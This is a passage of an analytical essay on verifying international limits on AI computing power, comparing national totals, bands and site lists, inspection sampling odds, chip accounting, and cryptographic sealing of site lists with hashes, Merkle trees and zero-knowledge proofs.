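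The chemical weapons inspectorate, the OPCW, has been a target too. In April 2018 Dutch authorities caught four Russian intelligence officers beside its headquarters in The Hague. The boot of their car held equipment for breaking into the OPCW's wireless network. The following year, internal documents about a suspected chemical attack in the Syrian town of Douma appeared online. An investigation found that two former inspectors had breached their duty of confidentiality.

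The documents in the Douma case concerned a politically contentious investigation. There is no well-known case of a company's declared production figures leaking from the OPCW, although thousands of industrial sites have been declared to it. This is fairly good evidence against frequent careless leaks, but much weaker evidence against espionage, because a spy who copied the database would want to keep the theft secret. A list of the world's AI data centres would also attract more capable spies than a list of factories that make chemicals for plastics.

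A designer should therefore assume that a capable rival may eventually read anything an inspectorate can read. Sealing the list cryptographically would help, because the inspectorate could then read only the parts already opened. If Country B's list leaked anyway, the most damaging entry might be a small cluster on a military base. B's government would probably judge the whole arrangement by how well it protected that entry.

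## How much cheating each form would let through

A country can cheat by understating the computing power at a listed site or by leaving a site off the list, and a rival needs different evidence to detect each.

Country A, with 8 million H100-equivalents at 200 sites, has more room to cheat than Country B, so it plays the cheat here.

### A total with no list behind it

Suppose Country A has 8 million H100-equivalents but declares 6.4 million. Country B can't inspect a national total, so it can only compare the figure with its own estimate from satellite images, sales figures and intelligence. If B estimates 8 million, give or take 20%, its range runs from 6.4 to 9.6 million, and the false total just fits inside it. The undeclared 1.6 million equal four fifths of B's own stock.

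A can't be sure of getting away with hiding this much, because it doesn't know B's estimate. If B put the stock at 8.5 million, B's range would start at 6.8 million and exclude A's figure, so a careful cheat would hide less. B could also be stricter by challenging any difference above 10%, but then errors in its own estimate would sometimes lead it to accuse A of lying when A had told the truth.

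### Counting chips from the factory

Country B can narrow its error by keeping accounts of A's chips:

stock now = earlier stock + chips made at home + imports − exports − chips scrapped

The percentages below are only an illustration:

| Item | H100-equivalents | Possible error |
|---|---|---|
| Stock a year ago | 4 million | 5%, or 200,000 |
| Chips made or imported since | 4.5 million | 2%, or 90,000 |
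| Chips exported or scrapped since | 500,000 | 20%, or 100,000 |
| Stock now | 8 million | 390,000, or about 5% |

The last line is the full sum of the errors, with no allowance for them partly cancelling, because a cheat would push them all in the same direction. A could now hide 390,000 H100-equivalents instead of 1.6 million, which is still as much as ten of its average sites hold.

About half of the remaining error comes from the old stock, and that part matters less each year. The 200,000 chips in doubt are 2.5% of A's stock today, but will be only 0.6% in two years if the stock keeps doubling every year. Countries that may want a treaty later therefore have a reason to start counting now.

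Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) argue in *Verification for International AI Governance* that, because the supply of compute is finite, the more of it a state accounts for, the less it can have left for undeclared work. A secret chip factory would make this calculation wrong, but they point out that a country that spends heavily on known production has less money and fewer skilled people for secret production.

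Public records are not yet good enough for accounts like these. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, Epoch AI couldn't trace about 4.5 million leading AI chips to a particular company. It attributes 1.12 million of these to China, and the rest belong to a mix of smaller companies and unknown owners. Governments could do better by demanding sales records from the few firms that supply the industry. Only three companies make high-bandwidth memory, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines that print the most advanced chips.

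*Article VI AI Chip Production Monitoring*, part of the earlier version of the MIRI draft, would have inspectors follow chips through testing and server assembly, and track EUV machines. It treats sales of chips between members as acceptable by default, but not sales of the machines. Chips last only a few years, but a country that built a chip industry and then left the treaty could keep making them for much longer.

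*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) suggests also inspecting the factories where a country makes its own chips. A factory's floor area and number of lithography machines put an upper limit on how many chips it can make. As with the chemical trade figures, a gap in the accounts would justify questions but wouldn't prove cheating.

### Bands and late figures

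A band adds its own width to these errors. If Country A declares that it has between 6 and 12 million H100-equivalents, it can add 4 million to its present stock, twice what B owns, without saying anything false. The declaration becomes false above 12 million, but if B's estimates err by 20%, B can't contradict it until A has more than 15 million, since 15 million less 20% is 12 million.

With chip accounts accurate to 5%, B could expose the lie once A had about 12.6 million. Better accounts would therefore prevent A from hiding most of the 3 million it could otherwise hide by lying, but they would not reduce the 4 million that the band allows.

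However, honest mistakes rarely make a band false. If A counted some rented chips twice and arrived at 8.3 million, its band would still be right even though its exact total was wrong. Bands therefore reduce the risk of a false accusation, which matters when one could wreck the agreement.

A delayed figure can be correct and complete but arrive too late to stop a forbidden training run. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) argues that monitoring "provides information, not a warning" if it finds such a run only after the developer has trained and copied the model.

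Delay makes a figure easier to check. By the time A publishes it, chip makers have reported their sales and builders have finished sites that were unclear in earlier satellite images. If this cut B's error from 20% to 10%, A could hide only 400,000 of the 4 million it had a year ago. So delayed figures are better for learning whether a government tells the truth than for catching a breach in time.

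### Inspecting a list at random

With a site list, Country B's inspectors can visit places and count. They don't need to visit all of them. If the list has *N* sites, *r* of the entries are false, and the inspectors choose *n* sites at random, their chance of finding at least one false entry is

1 − C(*N* − *r*, *n*) ÷ C(*N*, *n*)

C(*N*, *n*) is the number of ways to choose *n* sites from *N*. The fraction is the share of those choices that miss every false entry.

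Suppose 10 of A's 200 entries are false and the inspectors visit 20 sites. Their first visit has a 190 in 200 chance of reaching an honestly declared site, their second a 189 in 199 chance, and so on. Multiplying all 20 fractions gives a 34% chance of missing every false entry, and so a 66% chance of finding at least one. Other combinations give:

| False entries among 200 | 10 sites inspected | 20 sites inspected | 40 sites inspected |
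|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 10% | 20% |
| 5 | 23% | 41% | 68% |
| 10 | 41% | 66% | 90% |
| 20 | 66% | 89% | 99% |

If A left the same ten entries false and the inspectors drew a new sample of 20 each year, their chance would rise to 88% after two years and 96% after three.

Ten false entries that each concealed half of an average site would hide only 200,000 H100-equivalents. To hide 1.6 million, A would need 80 such entries, and the chance that 20 random visits would miss all of them is less than 1 in 10,000. A could easily hide that much in a bare total, but would almost certainly be caught if it had to declare a site list and spread the lie over many listed sites.

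A single false entry for A's largest site could hide several hundred thousand, and a random sample of 20 would include that site only 10% of the time. The inspectors should therefore visit the largest sites every year and sample the rest. This seems worthwhile even though, if they always visited the top five and chose 15 of the other 195 at random, their chance of finding at least one of ten false entries among the smaller sites would fall from 66% to 56%.

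The calculation assumes that an inspector always recognises a false entry. If inspectors noticed only half of the false entries they visited, their chance of finding at least one would drop from 66% to about 40%. Harack and colleagues are fairly optimistic about such visits, because someone walking through a data centre would mostly see what they came to check: the layout, the hardware and its connections. But they think that even one thorough inspection could be a substantial task, and that frequent checks of every chip would be infeasible. Wasil and colleagues suggest giving each chip a unique identifier, which inspectors could compare with the declared inventory.

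Very small violations would probably go undetected whatever form the declarations take. Baker and colleagues warn that such violations may be hard to tell from statistical noise using methods based on sampling and approximation.

No calculation can determine how many inspections are enough, because that depends on how much uncertainty a government will accept. Daley recalls the talks on a nuclear test ban in early 1963, when the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year and the United States wanted seven. Both numbers reflected that kind of judgment, and neither came from a seismologist. The treaty signed that year left out underground tests, which were the ones that needed inspecting. If those quotas applied to random visits to A's 200 sites, with ten false entries, three inspections would have a 14% chance of finding at least one and seven would have a 31% chance. The comparison is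 a little unfair, since inspectors looking for nuclear tests would have gone to the sites of suspicious tremors rather than random places.

In the worked example of Coe and Vaynman's model, a deal became possible once the chance of detecting cheating reached about 53%, provided that openness revealed little else. If that is the standard, twenty random inspections would meet it for false entries.

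### Sites that are not on the list

Now suppose Country A lists 160 sites truthfully and leaves out 40 average ones, which again hides 1.6 million H100-equivalents. The list has no false entries, so *r* is zero and the formula gives a zero chance of detection, even if inspectors visit all 160 listed sites.

Harack and colleagues attribute this problem to the fact that a state can easily show that it has something but can hardly show that it has nothing else. Baker and colleagues add that a verification system is roughly as strong as its weakest part, because a sensible cheat looks for that part. If B has a 66% chance of finding false entries and a 20% chance of finding omitted sites, A will omit sites. Doubling the inspections from 20 to 40 would raise B's chance of finding false entries to 90%, but A's chance of being caught would still be 20%.

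A could also do a little of both and keep each violation too small to provoke a response. Baker and colleagues suggest halving the threshold for each kind of violation, so that two small ones can't add up to a large one.

Chip accounts are B's best defence, because they cover chips wherever they are. A's shortened list adds up to 6.4 million H100-equivalents, while B's accounts show 8 million, give or take 390,000, so at least 1.2 million are missing from the list. The accounts don't show where the missing chips are, so B also needs satellites, informants or intelligence to identify a particular building. It then needs the right to visit a site that A never declared. Arms controllers call such a visit a challenge inspection, and the Chemical Weapons Convention already provides for these at short notice. Harack and colleagues warn that a state could abuse this right to look at sites unrelated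 to the agreement, so its scope needs careful limits.

How much a country could hide depends largely on the size of the sites it leaves out. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, satellites can reliably detect facilities that use more than 10 megawatts, or about 10,000 H100-equivalents, but may miss smaller ones. A's average site is four times that threshold. To find smaller sites, Scher and colleagues propose that domestic authorities work with international inspectors, using compulsory reports, sales records and interviews with people who know how to build data centres. This could work well against a company that hides chips from its government, but it is much weaker if the government is hiding them.

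Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that, as the amount of compute that matters shrinks, finding hidden sites becomes impractical sooner than controlling known chips or tracking new ones. Yet two of the eight treaty proposals they compared include no method for finding hidden sites. If a treaty tracked every new chip, inspectors would have to search for hidden stocks only once, when a country joined.

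### How three reviews rate the methods

Three of these works review the ways to find undeclared chips or sites in some detail:

| Method | Baker and colleagues | Harack and colleagues | Wasil and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracking chips | A main method, though chips already sold are a problem | Useful for showing who controls which chips | Customs checks have precedents, but automatic location tracking needs more research |
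| Satellites | A supplement only | Good for the rough scale of a site | A valuable starting point |
| Whistleblowers | A main method and quick to set up, but of uncertain reliability | Useful when little is at stake, severely limited when much is | Can reveal what outsiders can't see, but reports may be false or incomplete |
| National intelligence | A main method, with uncertain effectiveness | Important for exposing gaps, but not dependable | Can find what satellites miss, but is hard to discuss openly |
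| Inspecting suspected sites | A supplement, because other evidence must first identify the site | Feasible within carefully agreed limits | Strong where the host allows access, but intrusive and expensive |

Baker and colleagues disagree with Harack and colleagues most about whistleblowers. Baker and colleagues argue that large AI projects involve too many people to keep a secret easily. OpenAI's paper on GPT-4 lists 287 contributors, and Google's on Gemini lists 1,254. Harack and colleagues reply in effect that a government can control whom inspectors meet and whom it employs on secret work. Their doubts seem well founded for a hidden data centre, because those author lists mostly leave out the people who build and maintain data centres, and a government can choose such people for their loyalty. Baker and colleagues accept that much depends on how loyal the staff are, and expect automation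 to reduce the number of staff.

None of the three relies on a single method. If satellites had a 40% chance of finding A's missing sites, informants 30% and intelligence 20%, and the three were independent, their combined chance would be

1 − 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.8 ≈ 66%

Detection methods may not be independent, since a government that hides its secrets well from one probably hides them well from others. But Baker and colleagues point out that trying to defeat one method can make cheating easier to detect by another, because the effort involves more people.

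If B learned of a hidden site from a spy, it might also be unable to present the evidence without endangering the source, a problem Harack and colleagues call the disclosure dilemma. With a site list, B could at least send an inspector to a listed address and obtain evidence it could show to others.

### Matching the form to the purpose

The table compares the forms for Countries A and B. The delayed total assumes that both stocks double every year.

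| Form | Level | A's lead | Largest cluster | Locations | What a rival or inspector can check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| National band | A 6–12 million, B 1.5–3 million | Between 2 and 8 to 1 | Hidden | Hidden | Whether estimates or chip accounts fall outside the band |
| National total | A 8 million, B 2 million | 4 to 1 | Hidden | Hidden | Whether the total fits estimates and chip accounts |
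| Total one year late | A 4 million, B 1 million | 4 to 1 a year ago | Hidden | Hidden | The same, with more evidence but less time to respond |
| Total and size of largest site | A 8 million, B 2 million | 4 to 1 | A 1 million, B 200,000 | Hidden | The same, and whether satellites show a larger site |
| Site list with a band for each site | A wide range, such as 1.4–4.4 million for B | Only roughly | Within a band | Shown | Whether a listed site exists and fits its band |
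| Exact site list | A 8 million, B 2 million | 4 to 1 | A 1 million, B 200,000 | Shown | The chips at any listed site, and whether the sum fits the chip accounts |

Any of these forms may do if declarations are meant only to build confidence. Harack and colleagues note that confidence-building measures, including those under the Biological Weapons Convention, aren't meant to be verified. A band or a bare total is enough for this purpose, and a site list would reveal far more than needed.

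Rivals that want warning of a sudden build-up need recent figures. Daley considers an arrangement in which the United States and China keep competing but tell each other before they start very large training runs. He regards warning as a weaker bargain than a limit on capabilities, since both sides can keep developing them. A country that is behind may welcome it, but a leader that expects a short lead to bring a lasting advantage has little reason to join. A prompt total of chip stocks would give that kind of warning, and so would a fairly narrow band with advance notice of any move to a higher one. Daley also warns that aggregate figures can reveal more than they seem to. Combined with power use, hiring and satellite images, a series of them might show how fast a country could mobilise its computing power.

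A binding cap on the national stock requires the parties to decide how large a breach they could tolerate. Suppose Country A's cap is 8 million and Country B could tolerate an excess of 500,000. Estimates that err by 20%, or 1.6 million, are too rough to detect a breach of that size. Chip accounts accurate to 390,000 are just accurate enough to reveal a breach larger than B could tolerate, so a prompt total backed by such accounts could support the cap. But if the accounts showed an excess, A could blame a bookkeeping error, and inspectors would need a site list to settle the dispute.

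If the cap applies to the size of clusters, national totals and bands do not help. Inspectors need a list of every large site, regular visits to those sites and a way to look for undeclared ones. Limits on individual training runs would also need the records of use described earlier.

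## Sealing the site list and opening it in stages

A government may be able to write a complete site list long before it is willing to show the list to a rival. In the meantime, it can use cryptography to commit to the list. The government gives the rival a short code computed from all the entries, then reveals the entries later, a few at a time. If it has changed an entry since then, that entry will not match the code.

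Arms controllers have discussed for decades how to seal a list and open it in stages. Garwin (1990), in *Verification of Limits on Conventional Forces in Europe (CFE)*, proposed that every battalion in Europe send the other side an encrypted list of its weapons each day. Inspectors would pick a battalion and receive the key to its list. Garwin compared the encrypted file to a "perfectly secure envelope" that nobody could forge or destroy.

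*A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification* (Philippe, Glaser and Felten, 2019) sets out a full design for North Korea. The declaring state keeps the contents itself instead of giving them to a third party, as it would in an ordinary escrow, and its rival has only the code.

### How a hash seals an entry

A hash function is a public procedure that turns a text of any length into a code of fixed length. The widely used SHA-256 produces 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. The same text always gives the same code, but changing "40,000 H100-equivalents" to "40,001" gives a completely different one.

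A hash works as a seal because it is easy to compute and extremely hard to reverse. Finding two texts with the same hash is also extremely hard, so a state can't seal one entry and later reveal another. Philippe and colleagues estimate that brute force takes about 2^*n* attempts to reverse an *n*-bit hash and 2^(*n* ÷ 2) to find a matching pair. With 256 bits, even finding a matching pair, the easier attack, takes about 3 × 10³⁸ attempts, or about ten trillion years for a machine making a billion billion attempts per second.

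These figures assume that the text is hard to guess, but a line in a site list isn't. Suppose Country B knows the address of one of Country A's data centres and the format of the entry, but not the capacity. If A rounds capacities to the nearest thousand and has no site above 1 million, B can hash all 1,000 possible entries and see which one matches A's hash. *Verifiable Settlement and Pricing for Local Energy Markets* (2026) describes the same danger for account balances in an electricity-trading system. A can prevent this by adding a long random number to each entry before hashing it, because B would then have to guess that number too.

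Philippe and colleagues also include a random number from an outside party, such as the inspectors. If B supplies it, the seal for each entry is

code = H(A's random number, B's random number, entry)

where H is the hash function. B's number proves that A made the seal after receiving it and didn't reuse an old one. To open the entry, A reveals the text and its own random number, and B repeats the calculation.

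### One code for 200 sites

If Country A hashed its whole list as a single text, it would later have to reveal everything or nothing. A Merkle tree lets it reveal entries separately. A hashes each entry on its own, and the resulting codes are the "leaves" of the tree. It then joins the codes in pairs, hashes each pair, and repeats this with the results until a single code, the "root", remains. A gives B only the root.

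The number of leaves has to be a power of two, so A's 200 sites need a tree of 256. A fills the other 56 leaves with sealed blanks, which look just like real entries. To open one site, A reveals its entry and eight further codes: one for the neighbouring leaf, one for the neighbouring pair, one for the neighbouring group of four, and so on up to the other half of the tree. Together the eight codes cover

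1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 + 32 + 64 + 128 = 255

leaves, which is every leaf except the open one, without revealing what any of them contains. B hashes its way up the tree and checks that it arrives at the root it received at the start. The eight codes take up only 256 bytes, and a list twice as long would need just one more.

Each leaf can also stand for a single object. Glaser's (2021) seminar slides, *Managing Sensitive Information for Nuclear Arms Control Verification*, show a sealed list of 16 warheads. When inspectors visit Site C, the host opens the lines for the four warheads there and leaves the other twelve sealed. If Country A sealed a list of 8 million chips, it would need about 8.4 million leaves, but opening one leaf would take only 23 further codes.

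### The North Korean design

When Philippe and colleagues wrote, the United States wanted North Korea to declare all its nuclear and missile sites. North Korea feared that the declaration would become a target list if the talks failed. The researchers proposed that North Korean diplomats arrive with the root written on a piece of paper.

Philippe and colleagues' tree has a leaf for every place in North Korea, whether or not there is anything there. The places are points on a grid covering 7 degrees of longitude and 6 of latitude, with a point at every minute of arc (roughly every mile), for a total of 7 × 6 × 60² = 151,200 points. Each point's coordinates, written as 18 binary digits, give the path from the root to its leaf, with 0 for left and 1 for right. The researchers expected 100 to 200 real sites, so well over 99% of the leaves would commit North Korea to saying that nothing was there.

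Each site's entry has an outer layer that gives the facility's type, coordinates and status, and a hash of an inner layer. The inner layer lists the numbers of warheads and missiles and the amounts of uranium and plutonium. North Korea could reveal that a storage site existed and keep the inner layer sealed until shortly before an inspection.

Inspections test whether the opened entries are correct. Philippe and colleagues would prefer the United States to have sites picked at random, but expect that North Korea might want to start with sites that are less sensitive or already known. To test completeness, the United States can name the coordinates of a suspicious place, and North Korea must open that leaf. If the site is on the list, inspectors visit it in due course. If the leaf is blank, they carry out a special inspection to check whether anything there should have been declared. A state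 that expects such challenges has a reason to list everything from the start.

A grid would also work for a much larger country. At the same resolution, a country spanning 60 degrees of longitude and 25 of latitude has 5.4 million points, and opening a leaf takes 23 further codes. But if Country A's 200 sites were scattered over millions of leaves, a random draw would almost always pick a leaf with no site. The short tree of 256 leaves is better for random draws, but A could cheat by using the spare leaves to list the same site twice with different capacities, then opening whichever version it preferred.

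A could prevent both problems by sealing a short list and a grid at the same time. The grid leaf for each site would contain the site's line number in the short list. If a draw picked line 212 and the grid leaf for that address contained line number 57, B would know that A had entered the site twice.

### A schedule for Country A

Suppose Countries A and B agree to seal their lists on the same day and open them in four steps. Both should use a tree with 256 leaves. If B used the smallest tree that fits its 50 sites, A would learn that B had at most 64 sites.

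In the first step, A hands over its codes and declares a capacity band of 6 to 12 million H100-equivalents, revealing nothing else. B can't yet check A's promise, because a sealed list of nonsense looks exactly like an honest one, so B should concede little in return.

A then opens the sites that outsiders already know. Koopmanschap and Barten cite 15% as the share of the world's chips in known buildings. If the same share holds for A, this step covers 1.2 million H100-equivalents, which could be A's largest site and five others with 40,000 each. A reveals exact chip figures for these sites but no new addresses. B learns little about A's honesty, because even a cheat would list well-known sites truthfully. The visits can still be used to test the counting rules, as suggested earlier.

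In the third step, which is the real test, the two sides draw 26 of the 250 unopened leaves at random, and about 20 of them are sites. Neither government should control the draw. *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party* (2026) describes a scheme in which the owner of the data names a public source of random numbers when sealing the list, and the source's later output determines which items the owner must open. If the two governments trust no such source, they could each seal a number, reveal both numbers together, and use the sum to select the leaves.

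Once the draw has picked a site, its chips have to stay where they are until inspectors arrive. Garwin (2001), in *Technologies and Procedures to Verify Warhead Status and Dismantlement*, proposed the same freeze for warheads. Inspectors could then follow a procedure like the one that *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) sets out for American export controls. The data centre sends its inventory with serial numbers, a map of its server racks and its delivery records, and the inspectors check a random sample of chips. They don't need many. Garwin calculated in 1990 that if the first 23 weapons found in a random search all appear on the list, unlisted weapons probably make up less than 10% of those present. If 10% of the chips in a building were unlisted, 23 random checks would find at least one with a probability of

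1 − 0.9²³ ≈ 91%

If ten entries were false, the 20 visits would also have about a two-thirds chance of reaching at least one of them, according to the sampling formula used earlier.

Random openings also let B estimate A's national total from the share of blanks and the average size of the opened sites. If site sizes vary by about as much as their average, the estimate for the unopened sites would typically be off by about 22%, putting A's total at very roughly 6.5 to 9.5 million. A government that chose a wide band to hide its total would lose much of that secrecy while most of its addresses were still sealed.

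In the last step, A opens the remaining 174 sites. A would probably want to open its most sensitive entries, such as a military cluster, last, but each unopened site has about a 10% chance of being drawn in the third step. The layers would let A agree to reveal only the province and a capacity band if a military site were drawn, and leave the address sealed until the end.

| Step | Sites open | Capacity shown | What B keeps if the talks collapse |
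|---|---|---|---|
| Sealed list and band | 0 | None | The band and codes it can't read |
| Sites already known | 6 | 1.2 million | Exact chip counts at six familiar addresses |
| Random openings | About 26 | About 1.9 million | About 20 new addresses and a rough national total |
| The rest | 200 | 8 million | The complete site list |

After a collapse in the third step, about 87% of A's sites would still be sealed, and the chip counts B had learned would soon be out of date.

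B's main risk is that A will refuse to open a false entry once the draw picks it. A can break off the talks over some other dispute, and B can't tell whether A lied or really lost patience. The agreement should therefore set a short deadline for opening a drawn leaf and treat a refusal as a violation. The same rule has to cover lost random numbers, because A could otherwise avoid opening a false entry by claiming to have lost its number.

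### Proving a total without opening the list

The first step would be more useful to Country B if it could check the sealed list's total, which an ordinary Merkle tree doesn't allow. Cryptocurrency exchanges use such trees to prove to customers that they have counted everyone's deposits, but *LPOR* (2026) notes that the public can't recompute the total from the root.

A different kind of seal makes addition possible. *A ZK-SNARK based Proof of Assets Protocol for Bitcoin Exchanges* (2022) describes an earlier scheme, Provisions, in which an exchange seals each customer's balance with a Pedersen commitment. For a site with capacity *x* and random number *r*, this seal is

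*C* = *g*^*x* × *h*^*r*

where *g* and *h* are public numbers and the arithmetic starts again from zero after a very large number, as a clock does after twelve. Multiplying the seals of two sites adds the capacities inside them:

*C*₁ × *C*₂ = *g*^(*x*₁ + *x*₂) × *h*^(*r*₁ + *r*₂)

If A gives B all 256 of these seals, B can multiply them to get a seal on A's national total. A can then open that seal while keeping the individual sites secret.

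A could cheat by entering a site with minus 1 million H100-equivalents, which would lower the total. To rule this out, A must prove that every entry lies within a sensible range. *Mitigating Collusion in Proofs of Liabilities* (2026) uses different mathematics for the sum but also relies on a range proof, in which the prover writes each value in binary. A would prove that each capacity fits in 21 binary digits, and so lies between 0 and about 2.1 million, without revealing the digits. This is a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces the other side that a statement is true without revealing anything else.

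A can use the same method to prove that its total is under a cap. With a cap of 10 million and a stock of 8 million, A proves that the cap minus the stock is zero or more, without revealing to B that the difference is 2 million. Provisions works the same way, by proving that an exchange's assets minus its debts are not negative.

A cap is easier to prove than a minimum, though, because leaving sites off the list makes the total smaller. If A omitted 40 average sites, the sealed list would add up to 6.4 million and pass easily. B should therefore also ask for proof of a minimum. In the earlier example, B's records of chip production and trade implied that A had at least 7.6 million. A list missing 40 sites would fail that test, and B would discover the shortfall before A had opened a single address. Sealing may help most by tying the national total to a particular list, which A can't change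 later to fit what inspectors find.

Perry and Zhukov (2025), in *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads*, apply zero-knowledge proofs to arms control. Each warhead has a "passport". Whenever the owner moves, repairs or dismantles the warhead, it adds a sealed entry and sends the other side a proof that the entry obeys the treaty's rules. One rule sets how long a journey may take, and another lists where dismantlement is allowed. If a blizzard delays a train, the owner proves that it has flagged an exception and unseals its explanation. Because the seals also hide the number of warheads, the system proves that each recorded step is legal but not that the total is below a limit. Proving that would also require a sum proof.

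Their prototype suggests that the computing needed for chip proofs would be manageable. One rented server took about 37 minutes to prepare a proof and about 0.023 seconds to check it. Country A made or imported 4.5 million H100-equivalents last year. If each counted as one chip and needed one proof, about 320 such servers running all year could produce the proofs. Proofs for whole racks would need far fewer servers.

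### Where sealing fails

A seal can show that a record hasn't changed since a certain date, but not that the record was true. In the electricity-trading system, a mismatch with the sealed record reveals an inconsistency, but not which figure matches the electricity delivered. If Country A leaves a site off its list, opening the whole list won't reveal the site. Exchanges have some protection against this, because a customer whose deposit is missing can complain. For compute, the nearest equivalent might be a chip maker checking that every chip it had sold appeared on somebody's list.

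Hosts can also hide chips at listed sites, either in secret rooms or by moving them during a visit, and sealing the site list doesn't affect either method. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) warns that a host could move chips ahead of the inspectors, and suggests searching whatever leaves the rooms they haven't yet reached.

The escrow deals with sites missing from the list by allowing challenges to named coordinates, but a challenge reveals what the challenger knows. If B names a warehouse that it learned about from a spy, A may work out how B found it. B can hide its real suspicions among innocent addresses, though this requires more inspections. B can also use challenges to identify sites that are on the list but still sealed. If B names a large building with many cooling units and A confirms that it is listed, B has identified an AI site ahead of schedule.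 A would want a yearly limit on challenges, and B would want that limit to be high enough to deter A from hiding anything.

A stock of chips is also harder to freeze than a stock of warheads. The North Korean plan began with a freeze, under which the state would stop production and agree not to move weapons between sites. A's stock may double in a year, so a site that had 40,000 H100-equivalents when A sealed the list might have 80,000 when the inspectors arrive, even if A's declaration was accurate. A would have to seal a new list every few months. Philippe and colleagues suggest that each new commitment include the hash of the previous one, which binds the state to all its earlier commitments. A would need fresh random numbers each time, because B could use repeated ones to work out which parts of the list had not changed.

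A government that expected a treaty in a few years could benefit from such a history. Glaser and Philippe (2017), in *Cryptographic Escrow of Nuclear Warhead Inventories for Early Commitment and Non-intrusive Verification*, point out that early sealed records would later help a state show where its weapons had come from. Garwin noted in 2001 that states could start exchanging such codes before agreeing to reveal anything. If A and B sealed their lists every quarter for two years before a treaty, they would have eight old lists each to compare with chip sales. A false history would have to fit evidence that neither government could have foreseen when it sealed its lists.

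Hash functions can also become less secure over time. Garwin recommended SHA-1, but in 2017 researchers found its first collision, meaning two different documents with the same code. A collision wouldn't let B read A's list, but it might let A prepare an entry that it could open in two ways. Combining two functions reduces this risk, because a cheat would have to find a collision that worked for both. Perry and Zhukov pair the American SHA-256 with a Russian standard, partly because neither government trusts the other's cryptography. The United States and China could similarly pair SHA-256 with SM3, a Chinese standard.

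Honest mistakes can also make a hash check fail, because one wrong character in an archived entry is enough to spoil the match. In the working paper *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, Cankaya warns that a failed match doesn't show whether the cause was cheating or a technical fault, and wants the two sides to agree beforehand on how they will investigate.

### From warheads to chips

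There seems to be no detailed public proposal for sealing a national inventory of AI chips. The closest work from 2025 and 2026 is on sealing records of how known chips are used. In Cankaya's design, devices on a data centre's network cables record the centre's work, and a rival receives only hashes of the records. The rival can later demand random samples, which the owner opens inside a secure facility that reports only what the two sides have agreed. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) applies the method to all traffic entering and leaving a data centre.

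Both designs depend on knowing where the data centres are. A reader of *A System Overview* objected that it would fail if a government could build data centres its rival didn't know about. The reply, published with the objection as *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, accepts this and treats chip tracking as a separate problem, more political than technical. A sealed site list could fill part of that gap. The treaty draft by Scher and colleagues would instead let both powers see the full register within months.

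A sealed list would at least need no new equipment, since an ordinary laptop can hash 200 entries in a fraction of a second. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) reviews 20 ways of governing AI through hardware and finds that those a treaty would need most, such as meters built into chips, are the least mature.

Even so, no state is publicly known to have used a cryptographic escrow in a treaty. The talks with North Korea broke down in 2019 without any declaration. Perry and Zhukov's research team showed a prototype of the warhead system to the US State Department in 2023, but Russia had suspended New START that February. Officials may also distrust the idea. Garwin found that very few decision-makers would consider giving an adversary the identity and location of all their warheads, even in encrypted form, because they kept worrying that the tables might give away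 their secrets. Garwin turned from encrypted lists to hashes partly to reassure them, since a hash is too short to contain the list.
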